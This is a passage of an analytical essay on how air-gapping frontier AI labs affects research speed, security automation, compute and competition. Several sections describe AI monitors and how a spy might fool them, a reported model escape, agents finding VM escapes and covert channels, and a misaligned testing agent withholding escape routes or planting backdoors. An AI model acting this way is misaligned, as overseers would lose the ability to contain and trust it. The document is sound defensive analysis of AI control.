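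Sending plans to weaker models outside the enclave reduces the flow by far the most. A 500-word plan for an experiment is about 3 kilobytes, while an agent that writes continuously produces about 17 megabytes a day. If 300,000 agents each sent one plan an hour, they would send a total of 0.25 megabytes a second, which is below even the one-year cap.

How much worse the research gets depends on how far the weaker model lags behind the protected one, and each lab sets that gap when it decides which models to protect. A lab could let its second-best model work outside the enclave and lose little research quality, but a thief who got into the less protected part of the network could then steal a model nearly as good as the best. If only much older models work outside, theft matters less, but more experiments fail because of bad code. Because results can flow back into the enclave without limit,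 the protected model could read the logs of failed experiments, find some of the mistakes and send out corrected plans, but those experiments would have to run again.

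## Using AI agents to build and test the isolation

Screening files, testing code and approving commands take labour, and so does building the systems that require them. A lab with tens of thousands of research agents could assign some of them to security. If the agents do this work well, isolation could get cheaper to build and run as research becomes more automated, even as the remaining human checks get slower relative to the research.

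### Four tasks for AI

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that people who worry about stolen model weights overlook that labs will have powerful AI to help protect the weights when they matter most. He was thinking of AI making strict rules practical, whereas most people who make this sort of argument expect it to find and fix bugs. Labs could adopt these rules today but don't, because following them takes too much human work or because somebody would have to monitor the monitors. He concentrated on insiders because most outside attackers have to start by impersonating one.

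| Task | What the AI does | What it spares people |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads each command before it runs, blocks the most suspicious and flags doubtful ones | Inspecting every command a colleague runs |
| Trust displacement | Carries out risky jobs that staff request in plain English, so that staff no longer need the access themselves | Vetting and watching administrators with powerful access |
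| Fine-grained permissions | Works out exactly which files and services each program needs | Trial and error whenever a program fails for lack of a permission |
| Investigation | Reads the code and logs behind an odd event | Hours of reading for each alert |

Monitoring would help most with the two-person inspections that Ryan Greenblatt described. In the earlier illustration of ten twenty-minute inspections a day, a model that screened the commands and passed on one in 50 would cut the colleague's inspection time from more than three hours a day to twenty minutes a week. Agents would need a much more selective filter. If 30,000 of them each ran 100 commands a day, people would still have 60,000 inspections to do each day at a rate of one in 50, and 30 at a rate of one in 100,000.

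SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, lets an administrator specify in great detail what each program may do. Shlegeris says almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so tedious to configure, and that companies tend to choose a simpler tool with weaker protection. An AI agent could write a hundred lines of permissions, run the program, see what failed and try again, all in a few minutes.

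OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an AI monitoring system the company already uses. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

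The escape of 20 September tested this arrangement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the AI monitoring system noticed the model's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began investigating soon afterwards. But the automatic stop, a more ordinary piece of engineering, failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

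### Changing how people work

One commenter on Shlegeris's proposal, who had experience managing permissions, argued that giving people the least access their job requires isn't enough, and that the bigger gain comes from working out how they could do the job with less. Suppose a researcher copies a set of results off a protected machine every morning. An AI can write a rule that permits only that. Summarizing the results on the protected machine would be safer, because nobody would need to copy anything, but the researcher would have to give up a routine that works.

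People resist such changes, especially when they add steps, and the commenter doubted that AI alone could overcome this resistance at labs where annoyed employees can threaten to join a competitor. It might at a lab where asking an AI to do something was faster than doing it by hand, because staff would have their own reasons to switch. The commenter also pointed out that an AI can analyse only what the lab records, and that recording enough takes a large investment.

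The objection about habits gets weaker as agents take over the work. A lab can reduce an agent's access overnight and see which tasks fail, without having to persuade anyone. Shlegeris wrote in a later essay that agents might easily put up with the extra steps that detailed permissions create. The resistance would then come from the remaining human researchers.

A more serious difficulty is that Shlegeris assumed the AI doing the security work was not itself trying to undermine it. Another commenter argued that an AI with the power to block commands, investigate staff and edit logs would be the best target for a spy, as human system administrators are today. If an insider found a message that fooled the AI, it could help hide the attack. The same commenter thought security was a bad job to delegate in bulk because a security design can pass every test its builders think of and still fail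 against the first real attacker, whereas a lab can test whether a new model is better than the last.

Shlegeris's partial answer was that a spy gets few chances to practise. If a lab has a 50% chance of catching each attempt to fool the monitor, and fires anyone it catches, a spy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten attempts. The lab could also keep the investigating AI from reading text the suspect wrote, which would remove one way of manipulating it. He thought it plausible that security would turn out to be quite simple for a lab that made it a priority, but he didn't claim to have shown that reaching SL5 would be trivial, and he said he was very unsure how much these measures would reduce the overall risk.

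### Rebuilding software inside the lab

Agents could also write replacements for software that an isolated lab would otherwise have to bring in. The lab would then have fewer suppliers to trust and fewer updates to screen, and it could replace commercial products that it can't install on its own machines.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, suggests how fast this could be. Porting means rewriting software for another language or system. AI did most of the work while one engineer supervised, and the port covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The engineer would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour without sleeping to get through all of it, so tests or other models presumably did most of the checking.

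Porting a program is unusually easy to hand to agents because the original already works, so they can run both versions and compare the results. But an isolated lab replacing a commercial product would often have no source code to copy and would have to decide what the replacement should do.

The speed of the port is also weak evidence of security. Tests can confirm that a program does what its users expect, but they rarely show that it does nothing else. The 11 days it took to write the program don't show how much work it will need over the next five years. A lab that maintains its own version has to find the flaws in that version itself, and a fix that outsiders write for the original may not work in it.

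Rewriting a program doesn't remove the outside code it includes. Bun contains Brotli, a compression library developed by Google. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli that could let attackers run their own code. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version then. A lab that rewrote Bun and imported the latest official release of Brotli could have had the flaw in its air-gapped network for months.

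One advantage of in-house software is that a foreign intelligence service has to steal the code before its AI agents can search it for flaws, whereas it can study public code for as long as it likes. But thousands of outsiders test popular public software and report the flaws they find. For something as complicated as an operating system, a lab would probably do better with the public version, which it can also copy into the isolated environment cheaply.

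The services most worth rebuilding are probably those that would otherwise keep a lab connected to the outside, such as OpenAI's metrics, logging and authentication services. If agents can build adequate versions to run inside the isolated network, the lab can remove those connections. It still has to secure the new versions, but a mistake in one of them wouldn't open a direct route to the internet.

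### OpenAI's search for its own weaknesses

OpenAI has published the most about using AI to test a lab's containment. Its researchers used its most cyber-capable models to run teams of agents, and gave them isolated copies of its infrastructure along with code and configuration details. According to Diario TI, the agents' goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and exchanging information between environments that were supposed to be separate.

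In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI said that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and ways for separated agents to communicate. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They may still have found difficult routes, or easy ones that would have set off an alarm. OpenAI used the results to strengthen its defences and contributed fixes to open-source software.

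The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This could mean that few remained, or that these models couldn't find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today, but it hasn't said how much computing power it set aside for further testing. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants the limits on an agent to withstand sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach them. A lab with that aim has to repeat the tests whenever it has a more capable model.

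Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that tools built around these models "have secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted". This is OpenAI's claim about its own products, and it hasn't published a comparison to support it. A fair comparison would give human experts and agents identical copies of a system and the same budget, then count the serious flaws each group found. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports a smaller example that Brockman had given in August. An AI tool found 13 security problems on his own website in about 15 minutes and took about another hour to deal with them. That is fast, but a personal website is a much easier target than a frontier lab.

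Outside evidence is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Because the review took place earlier, it can't show whether the company's own agents would have missed the same problems. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences in the next round, which brings in outsiders but isn't an independent audit.

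### The price of finding a flaw

A separate OpenAI project gives a better idea of what AI security work costs. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. They confirmed 948 and drafted a patch for each. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the computing cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per flaw.

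The human work was harder to speed up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents found 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The first stage produced too many candidates for people to sort by hand, so agents sorted them. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days, and by then Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version.

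OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check for this mismatch.

If an expert charging $150 an hour took two hours to review each of the 948 flaws, the reviews would cost about $284,000, less than a quarter of the computing bill. The work would take one person almost a year, or a team of 20 about twelve working days. An isolated lab can afford such a team, but it might struggle to find 20 people with the right skills who could pass the vetting and would agree to work behind the air gap.

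### When agents rewrite sensitive code

Shlegeris himself gave the best argument that automation could make a lab harder to secure. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, he considered what happens if a lab has its agents rewrite the software that enforces its restrictions, including the scheduler (which decides whose job runs on which machine), the operating system and the drivers that connect the chips. A hidden flaw in any of this software could undermine every rule that depends on that software.

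He expects this mainly because computing would become scarcer relative to coding labor. He took the numbers from the AI 2027 scenario, in which by March 2027 the leading company has seven times as much computing as in mid-2025 and 200,000 agents that think at 30 times human speed. Those agents are equivalent to 6 million human coders, which he roughly estimated as 10,000 times as many as the company had before. The computing available per coder would therefore fall by a factor of 10,000 / 7, or about 1,400.

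Human researchers often waste computing to save their own time. They might rebuild a program's whole software environment instead of tracking down a conflict in it. If coding labour becomes plentiful while computing stays scarce, it makes sense to use more labour to save computing. Agents might coordinate carefully to share one server, where people would each use a separate machine.

Separate machines also provide security, because they make it harder for one agent to read or change another's work. Programs that share memory or processors can leak information to each other unless the lab gives up some efficiency to prevent it. So a lab could lose protection without writing any new sensitive software, just by dropping wasteful methods that happened to keep its agents apart.

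Other pressures do lead to new code. New networking equipment and chips need new control software, and agents may be able to make existing infrastructure run faster. Suppose a rewritten scheduler got 3 percent more work out of machines that cost $10 billion a year to run. The gain would be worth $300 million a year, and few labs would turn that down because of a risk nobody could quantify.

Isolation can create pressure to write new code. Shlegeris noted that a lab might rewrite off-the-shelf software because it feared backdoors, or need a lot of new code because stricter physical security ruled out its existing cloud provider. A lab that had prepared for years could use mature software when it switched to SL5, but a lab that hadn't prepared would probably have to let agents write much of the new infrastructure in a hurry.

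In the better case, agents work with the permissions of an ordinary researcher. They submit jobs to a scheduler that people maintain, and the scheduler stops those jobs from affecting anything else. Shlegeris based this case on Google DeepMind, because Google has strong security and runs its own data centres. Agents could still design new models, write training tasks and speed up the calculations run on the chips. He guessed that most efficiency gains would come from work like this, which doesn't require changing sensitive code, though he thought low-level network settings might be an exception. Even with only these permissions, agents conspiring against the lab could poison training data or run unauthorised copies of a model.

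His readers disagreed about how likely the worse case was. One argued that keeping workers apart is efficient in its own right because it stops one agent's mistake from spoiling everyone else's work, and that this matters more as the number of agents grows. Shlegeris replied that agents could get most of the benefit by agreeing on which files each may use, which would offer no protection against an agent that ignored the agreement.

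The reader doubted that agents would be reliable enough for this. The reader's complete guess was that they would have to follow the agreement 99.9999 percent of the time, while a superhuman coder might manage 99.99 percent. At 3 million actions a day, the required rate would allow 3 violations a day, and the superhuman coder would commit 300. If this is right, a lab would want enforced separation just to keep its experiments working, and would get the security as well.

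Another reader pointed out that chip and network suppliers keep much of their low-level code secret, so labs couldn't rewrite it. A third, who had worked on recommendations for SL5, suggested having an older, less dangerous model write the infrastructure before the lab trains the model it needs to contain. The older model might still plant a backdoor. The lab could reduce that risk with formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification, but someone trustworthy would have to write the specification.

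### Cheaper defences, but more of them

Whether AI makes security engineering cheaper overall depends on how much human work each component still needs and how many components the lab has to secure. Suppose people currently do all the work of securing each component, and agents take over 80 percent of it at almost no cost. The cost per component then falls by about 80 percent. If the lab has five times as many components to secure, it spends about as much as before, and with ten times as many it spends about twice as much.

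A lab can partly control this by keeping agents out of sensitive code and accepting that its machines will run less efficiently. In the scheduler example, it would give up 3 percent of its computing, which would probably slow its research by no more than 3 percent. This seems better than securing a scheduler that agents rewrite every week, at least until automated checks are reliable enough to replace human ones.

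Attackers gain from cheap AI labour too. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with up to a billion dollars, enough to pay for more than 800 runs the size of OpenAI's Linux search. The lab has some advantages, since it can give its agents the full details of its own systems and may have a better model than anyone outside. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the lab missed, and may find it more easily if the lab uses standard software.

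Patching also becomes more urgent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites a count by Google's threat intelligence group in which newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. An isolated lab has to bring in fixes for the vulnerabilities that affect its software, and each fix spends time in the staging area first. OpenAI warned that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an unpatched machine should be assumed to have full control of it.

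Behind an air gap, the lab's own research agents are among the users with limited accounts. If the lab delays every update by two weeks to screen it for attacks from outside, those agents also have two more weeks in which they could exploit any publicly known flaw the update fixes. The lab could reduce the delay by screening urgent fixes first or by having agents write temporary patches inside the air gap.

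One of the testing agents might also be misaligned, and it could choose not to report an escape route it found. The lab could plant 50 known flaws and see how many the agents report, but a capable model might recognise the planted ones and report only those. Adding other developers' open-weight models to the team would make it harder for all the testers to hide the same flaw.

The tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI found 948 flaws in October, compared with just over 24 comparable flaws found with an earlier cyber model in June. Differences in the size and method of the searches may explain some of the increase, but a lab can't assume that defences which held in June will hold against its next model. A full air gap would leave no external network connection to retest, so the lab could concentrate on testing the staging area, the encrypted links between sites, the enclave boundary and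 the machines its agents use.

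## Compute, sites and customers

A human researcher needs chips only for experiments, but an AI agent also runs on them, so every agent that tests a lab's defences uses chips that could have run an experiment. Agents can also propose experiments much faster than people can, so a lab with plenty of agents may have more ideas than it has chips to test. In that case, losing an hour of computing does more harm than losing an hour of a researcher's time, and isolation does harm mainly by limiting where a lab can put its chips and what it can use them for.

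OpenAI may be close to that point. In July 2026, it described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company also had more compute by then, so the agents may be only part of the reason.

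### Whether labour can replace compute

More labour can sometimes make up for less compute, because researchers with time to think can plan fewer, more careful experiments. But they eventually have to test their ideas at scale, and planning can't replace those tests.

Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute gets 10 percent cheaper relative to wages and a lab then uses about 20 percent more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. If the lab uses only 5 percent more, σ is about 0.5. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra agents can keep speeding up research on the same chips. Below 1, they are complements, and extra agents spend more of their time waiting for results. At 0, extra agents achieve nothing without extra chips.

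Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages and the rental price of the chips each lab probably used, then looked at how compute per employee changed as chips got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

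They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, as they may, so that a lab needs experiments near the size of its best model and not just raw compute. Each experiment of that size has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips have become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

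These estimates differ widely. If labour and compute start out equally important and a lab gets ten times the labour on the same chips, its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold under the estimate of 2.58 and does not rise under the estimate of 0. An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed a value of 1 in its main model, which would give a rise of about 3.2-fold.

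The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent, though the two estimates may use different definitions of research and training. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote this later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. The data in their earlier work also end before agents were doing much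 of the research.

The value of σ determines which losses a lab should worry about. The table shows how far research effort falls if isolation wastes 20 percent of a lab's labour or 10 percent of its compute. It uses Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where K is compute, L is labour and r = (σ − 1)/σ. The weights, the losses and the value of 0.5 for complements are assumptions.

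| | Effect of 20% less labour | Effect of 10% less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5), before automation | −11% | −5% |
| Complements, with ten times the labour | −2% | −9% |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58), before automation | −10% | −5% |
| Substitutes, with ten times the labour | −16% | −2% |

If labour and compute are complements, automation makes lost labour almost harmless and nearly doubles the damage from lost compute. If they are substitutes, the reverse happens, and anything that makes agents less productive, such as losing the web, does more damage than before. Complements seem more likely over a few months, because a frontier lab has to test its ideas at near full scale and can't quickly get more chips. But this is a judgement, and the better data suggest they are substitutes.

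To learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Any lab considering isolation could do this in a week.

Some kinds of labour may also stay scarce even when agents are plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, some of which only humans can do.

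### One building per enclave

Thiergart and colleagues apply their strictest rule about sites to the Weight Enclaves, requiring each one to fit inside a single facility. A lab may have enclaves at several sites, but it may not link them directly by network, and any transfer too big for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media.

They concede that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need methods very different from current practice. In ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results into an update to the model, and start on the next batch. A run with 100,000 updates over 90 days makes one every 78 seconds. With a courier who makes one trip a day, each site would make about 1,100 updates on its own between exchanges, and by then the copies of the model might have drifted too far apart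 to combine well. The problem is the time between trips rather than the amount of data, since a 10-terabyte model fits on a few disks.

Reinforcement learning might work better, because much of its computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which each site can run separately. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk for this kind of training, but only as a speculative example.

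For other training, a lab would have to fit each run into one building. If a lab had five equal sites and its final training runs needed 10 percent of its yearly compute (the estimate for OpenAI in 2024), those runs would take 36 days with every chip working together, but half a year in one building. The other four sites could carry on with experiments, so the lab wouldn't waste any chips, but its next model could arrive almost five months later. The real delay would be shorter, because a connected lab would rarely give every chip to one run. Automation makes such a delay more serious, because the next model would also be doing the lab's research.

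Work on finished models suffers much less. A courier can deliver a copy to each enclave, and agents elsewhere on the isolated network can send requests to whichever site has spare capacity. Experiments on small or older models can run outside the enclaves, where encrypted links between sites are allowed.

A lab could avoid the problem by building one enormous site, if it could find a location. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

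Isolation also makes it harder to rent computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated chip prices by matching each lab with its cloud provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft's Azure. An isolated lab couldn't use spare machines in an ordinary cloud building, because all SL5 Network hardware has to be in a sealed Red Zone. The provider would have to build one, and Thiergart and colleagues list how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question.

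Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the American government to own them. The government would first fund small pilot sites that can run finished models but can't do pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

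The biggest labs would probably find it easier to fund the secure sites than to build them quickly. If the sites cost $50 billion, that would be less than 6 percent of the $900.9 billion in long-term commitments that Anthropic has disclosed. A lab that isolated itself when only the pilot sites were ready could run its agents safely but would have nowhere safe to train their successor.

### Slower chips and later chips

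Thiergart and colleagues want data inside an enclave to stay encrypted everywhere, even on the cables between chips, except in the part of the chip that is computing with it. This is a strict form of confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the machine's own operator. Encrypting and decrypting the data takes time. No frontier lab appears to have published how much this slows a large training run, and Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate it.

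Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues (2026) write that existing trusted execution environments, the protected areas of hardware used for confidential computing, don't scale well. They add that with large workloads, these environments remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The researchers were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses. They consider the purely cryptographic alternative, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read, too slow to be practical.

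Today's AI chips also lack some features that the SL5 draft requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the host machine's main processor, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to control them. The makers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. Adding the missing features takes years because the manufacturer has to include them before it finalises the design, and the SL5 draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

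Waiting for those chips could reduce a lab's computing capacity far more than encryption would, assuming encryption slows computing by 5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months. If a lab's capacity grew at that rate but stayed three months behind a connected lab's, it would have 26 percent less at any given time. If it stayed seven months behind, it would have half as much. The lab could make up some of the difference with ordinary chips outside the enclaves, where the special requirements don't apply, but it couldn't train or run its protected models on them.

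### Chips that can't change jobs

The isolated network also needs chips for the agents themselves, and that demand is rising fast. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, while agents' token use within the company grew about 22-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI didn't publish the final share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any lab spends on running models for research.

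A lab without an air gap can move chips between customers and research to meet sudden demand. Consider a lab with 100,000 chips whose customers need 60,000 for half the day and 30,000 for the other half. Research can use the rest, which averages 55,000. The SL5 Network can't contain anything the public can reach, so an isolated lab would have to keep 60,000 chips outside it permanently. Research would then get 40,000, or 27 percent less.

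The real loss would depend on how much demand varies, and it may vary less for a company with customers around the world. The lab could also give the idle outside chips less sensitive work, such as using released models to write training data, and carry the results into the isolated site.

Moving chips permanently would be slow. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to inspect critical hardware before first use, so a lab couldn't bring in 10,000 chips for a busy week. Chips leaving an enclave might still hold traces of what they processed, so a cautious lab would probably wipe or destroy them before release.

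### Who pays for the chips

Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab that automates its research to depend less on customers for its value. If they are right, the more a lab automates its research, the less value it loses by disconnecting from customers.

OpenAI's growing use of agents fits this argument, since a company short of chips wouldn't use so many for agents unless it valued their work. But the 100-fold rise is in agents' share of research compute, so it shows OpenAI moving chips to agents from other research, not from customers.

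OpenAI charges customers $30 per million tokens written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, 30,000 internal agents each writing 50 tokens a second all year would produce about $1.4 billion worth of output. A lab that could sell all its capacity would give up roughly that much revenue to run them, and might well think their work was worth much more.

A valuable research result doesn't bring in cash until somebody buys the model built with it or invests in the company. Using outside data on the companies rather than audited accounts, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at frontier labs grows around threefold a year, with Anthropic as a notable exception. They note that labs pay for their spending largely with outside investment, not revenue.

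Investors fund labs because they expect sales later, so a lab that gave up selling would need backers who didn't expect a normal return, most likely a government. If Anthropic's commitments fell due evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, and few private investors would cover that for a company with no customers.

A lab could do without new money if its agents kept speeding up research on the chips it already had. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capability to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, and the company's models had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to nothing. That works out at 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely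 too high. They expect the return per point to keep rising, so the 15 percent threshold may not be far off. For now, a lab that wants to keep accelerating apparently still needs more chips every year and the money to pay for them.

Even a modest delay in reaching customers costs a lab revenue. If revenue triples every year and follows the release of new models, releasing each model three months later leaves revenue 24 percent lower at any given time. A lab that pays for 40 percent of its computing from revenue would then have about 10 percent less computing, unless investors made up the difference.

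### Research inside, customers outside

A lab could compromise by isolating its research and serving customers from a separate, connected network. It would keep its income, and its newest models and methods would stay behind the air gap until it decided to release them.

The model's weights are the largest thing that has to cross the air gap. Staff would copy them onto encrypted disks, carry them out and load them into the customer network, where a thief could then steal them. If a lab releases each model six months after finishing it, the air gap protects the weights for six months at most, unless the customer network also has strong defences.

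Deploying a model outside the isolated site would take some algorithmic secrets out with it. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.6's efficiency to better serving methods, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. GPT-5.6 Sol developed several of the company's efficiency improvements autonomously. An isolated lab whose agents found similar improvements would have to choose between keeping them inside and using them to serve customers more cheaply. With chips in short supply, it would be tempted to use them for customers.

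Safety testing would take place partly inside the isolated lab and partly outside it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip for automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. An isolated lab could run these tests inside in about three days with the equivalent of 10,000 A100s. But OpenAI also used outside experts and a limited preview with trusted partners. Those people would have to enter the sealed rooms or wait for the model to reach the customer network. If they found a serious flaw on that network, the lab would have to carry their report in, retrain the model and carry a new version out.

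Usage records and reports of new attacks would also come in through the staging area. Updates to the filters that block misuse would go out through it, and some would be urgent. OpenAI says it can update some of GPT-5.6's protections rapidly without retraining them from scratch. A lab would want to keep that ability on the customer network, so it would need enough skilled staff and computing outside the air gap to fix a problem without waiting for the researchers inside.

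## Whether an isolated lab falls behind connected rivals

If a frontier lab isolates itself while its competitors stay connected, slower testing and later chips give them a chance to overtake it. A lab with no competitors could accept these delays. A frontier lab can estimate in advance how much of a slowdown it could accept without being overtaken.

### How long a head start has to be

Suppose a connected lab needs *T* months to build a model with some important capability. An isolated lab starts *L* months ahead, meaning that the connected lab would need *L* months to get to where the isolated lab is today. The isolated lab has *T* − *L* months of work left at the connected lab's pace. But it works at only 1 − *d* of that pace, where *d* is the pace loss, so it needs (*T* − *L*) / (1 − *d*) months. That is less than *T* only if

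*L* > *d* × *T*

If rivals are 24 months from the goal and the lab has a 4-month head start, isolation can slow the lab by up to 17 percent before it falls behind. At 10 percent slower, the lab finishes in 22.2 months, almost two months ahead of its rivals. A 20 percent slowdown stretches its work to 25 months, so it finishes a month after them. The table gives the largest slowdown the lab can absorb for other head starts and distances from the goal.

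| Head start | 12 months to go | 24 months to go | 36 months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 months | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 9 months | 75% | 38% | 25% |

The same head start offsets a much smaller loss of pace in a long race. Suppose the race is to automate AI research, counting from the end of 2026. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, about 15 months later, and over that time a four-month head start offsets a 27 percent loss of pace. IFP, an American think tank, cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If that takes five years, the same head start offsets only a 7 percent loss. The pace losses in the earlier research-cycle example ranged from 7 to 23 percent, so a lab with a four-month lead could easily stay ahead for 15 months but fall behind within five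 years.

These limits may be too strict, because isolation doesn't slow every source of progress equally. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If isolation slowed only the work on algorithms, and by 20 percent, overall progress would slow by about 10 percent and a four-month lead would survive two years. If the lab also had to wait for secure chips, its progress would slow further.

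### What changes when research speeds up

The condition holds even if progress accelerates, as long as *d* stays the same. Suppose the connected lab's 24 months are split into six stages of 10, 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 months, because each new model speeds up work on the next. An isolated lab with a 20 percent pace loss takes 1.25 times as long to do the same work. It has already done 4 months' worth of the first stage, so its stages take 7.5, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.25 months. The total is 25 months, the same as with steady progress.

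Acceleration helps the isolated lab in one way, by shortening *T*. If AI cuts the connected lab's time from 24 months to 12, a four-month head start makes up for a 33 percent loss of pace instead of 17 percent.

But if the isolated lab does fall behind, faster progress widens the gap in capability. On Epoch AI's capability index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's models gained roughly a point a month between early 2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, a lab a month behind its rival has a model about one point worse. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave its model about ten points worse, a difference its customers would certainly notice.

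### When the pace loss grows

The pace loss will probably grow as research cycles get shorter, since a half-day check then takes up a larger share of each cycle. Suppose reaching the goal takes 400 research cycles, each depending on the result of the one before, and an isolated lab starts 80 cycles ahead.

| Length of a connected cycle | Pace loss from a half-day check | Connected lab finishes | Isolated lab finishes |
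|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 20% | after 800 days | after 800 days |
| 1 day | 33% | after 400 days | after 480 days |
| Half a day | 50% | after 200 days | after 320 days |

If each cycle takes two days, both labs finish at the same time. If each takes half a day, the isolated lab finishes four months after its connected rival, even though it again starts with a fifth of the work done. This is because it still waits half a day for a check in each of its 320 cycles. If it automated the check and cut the wait to about an hour, it would finish in 176 days, more than three weeks before its rival.

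As before, a lab that runs many experiments at once would lose less. But a lab that tests isolation today and measures a tolerable slowdown shouldn't assume that the result will hold for two years. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a rival that will finish in 24 months. Isolation slows the lab by 10 percent at first, then by 25 percent from halfway through its remaining work. The lab needs 24.4 months and narrowly loses, though it would have won comfortably if the slowdown had stayed at 10 percent.

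### Whether a small gap stays small

A lab that falls a little behind might stay a little behind or lose more ground with every new model, depending on how much a better model speeds up research on the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, the research improves algorithmic efficiency (so a lab needs less computing to reach a given capability), and the higher efficiency produces better AI. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the loop's overall strength, *s*. Growth speeds up with each improvement if *s* is above 1, and slows down if *s* is below 1 unless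 somebody adds more people or chips.

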